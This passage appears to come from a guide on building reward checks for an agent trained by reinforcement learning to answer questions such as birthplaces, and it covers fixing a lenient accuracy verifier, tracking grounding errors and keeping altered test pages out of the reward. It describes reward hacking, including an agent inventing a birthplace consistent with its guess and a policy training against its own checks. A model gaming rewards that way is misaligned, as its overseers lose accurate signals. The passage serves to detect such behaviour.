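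Suppose 38 of 40 answers that name several countries pass the accuracy check before the repair and none pass after it. The designer should then submit "USA" and "United States of America" as well, to check that the stricter verifier still accepts them. For grounding, suppose 30% of well-supported answers are wrong at step 100 and 55% at step 300. The first figure might only mean that the questions are hard, but the rise is a warning if the questions at both steps are similarly difficult. Retraining without the grounding component, as in the ablations of TIER, would show whether the component helps at all, but it would require another full run.

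The consistency repair is the weakest of the three, because an agent can invent a birthplace that matches its guess. The altered pages would still expose that agent, as long as the designer keeps them out of the reward. Otherwise, the policy would train against them too, and the designer would need a new test. Reading 60 of the accepted rollouts by hand can reveal problems that none of the three components measures, such as an agent that finds the right birthplace and then repeats the same search ten times.
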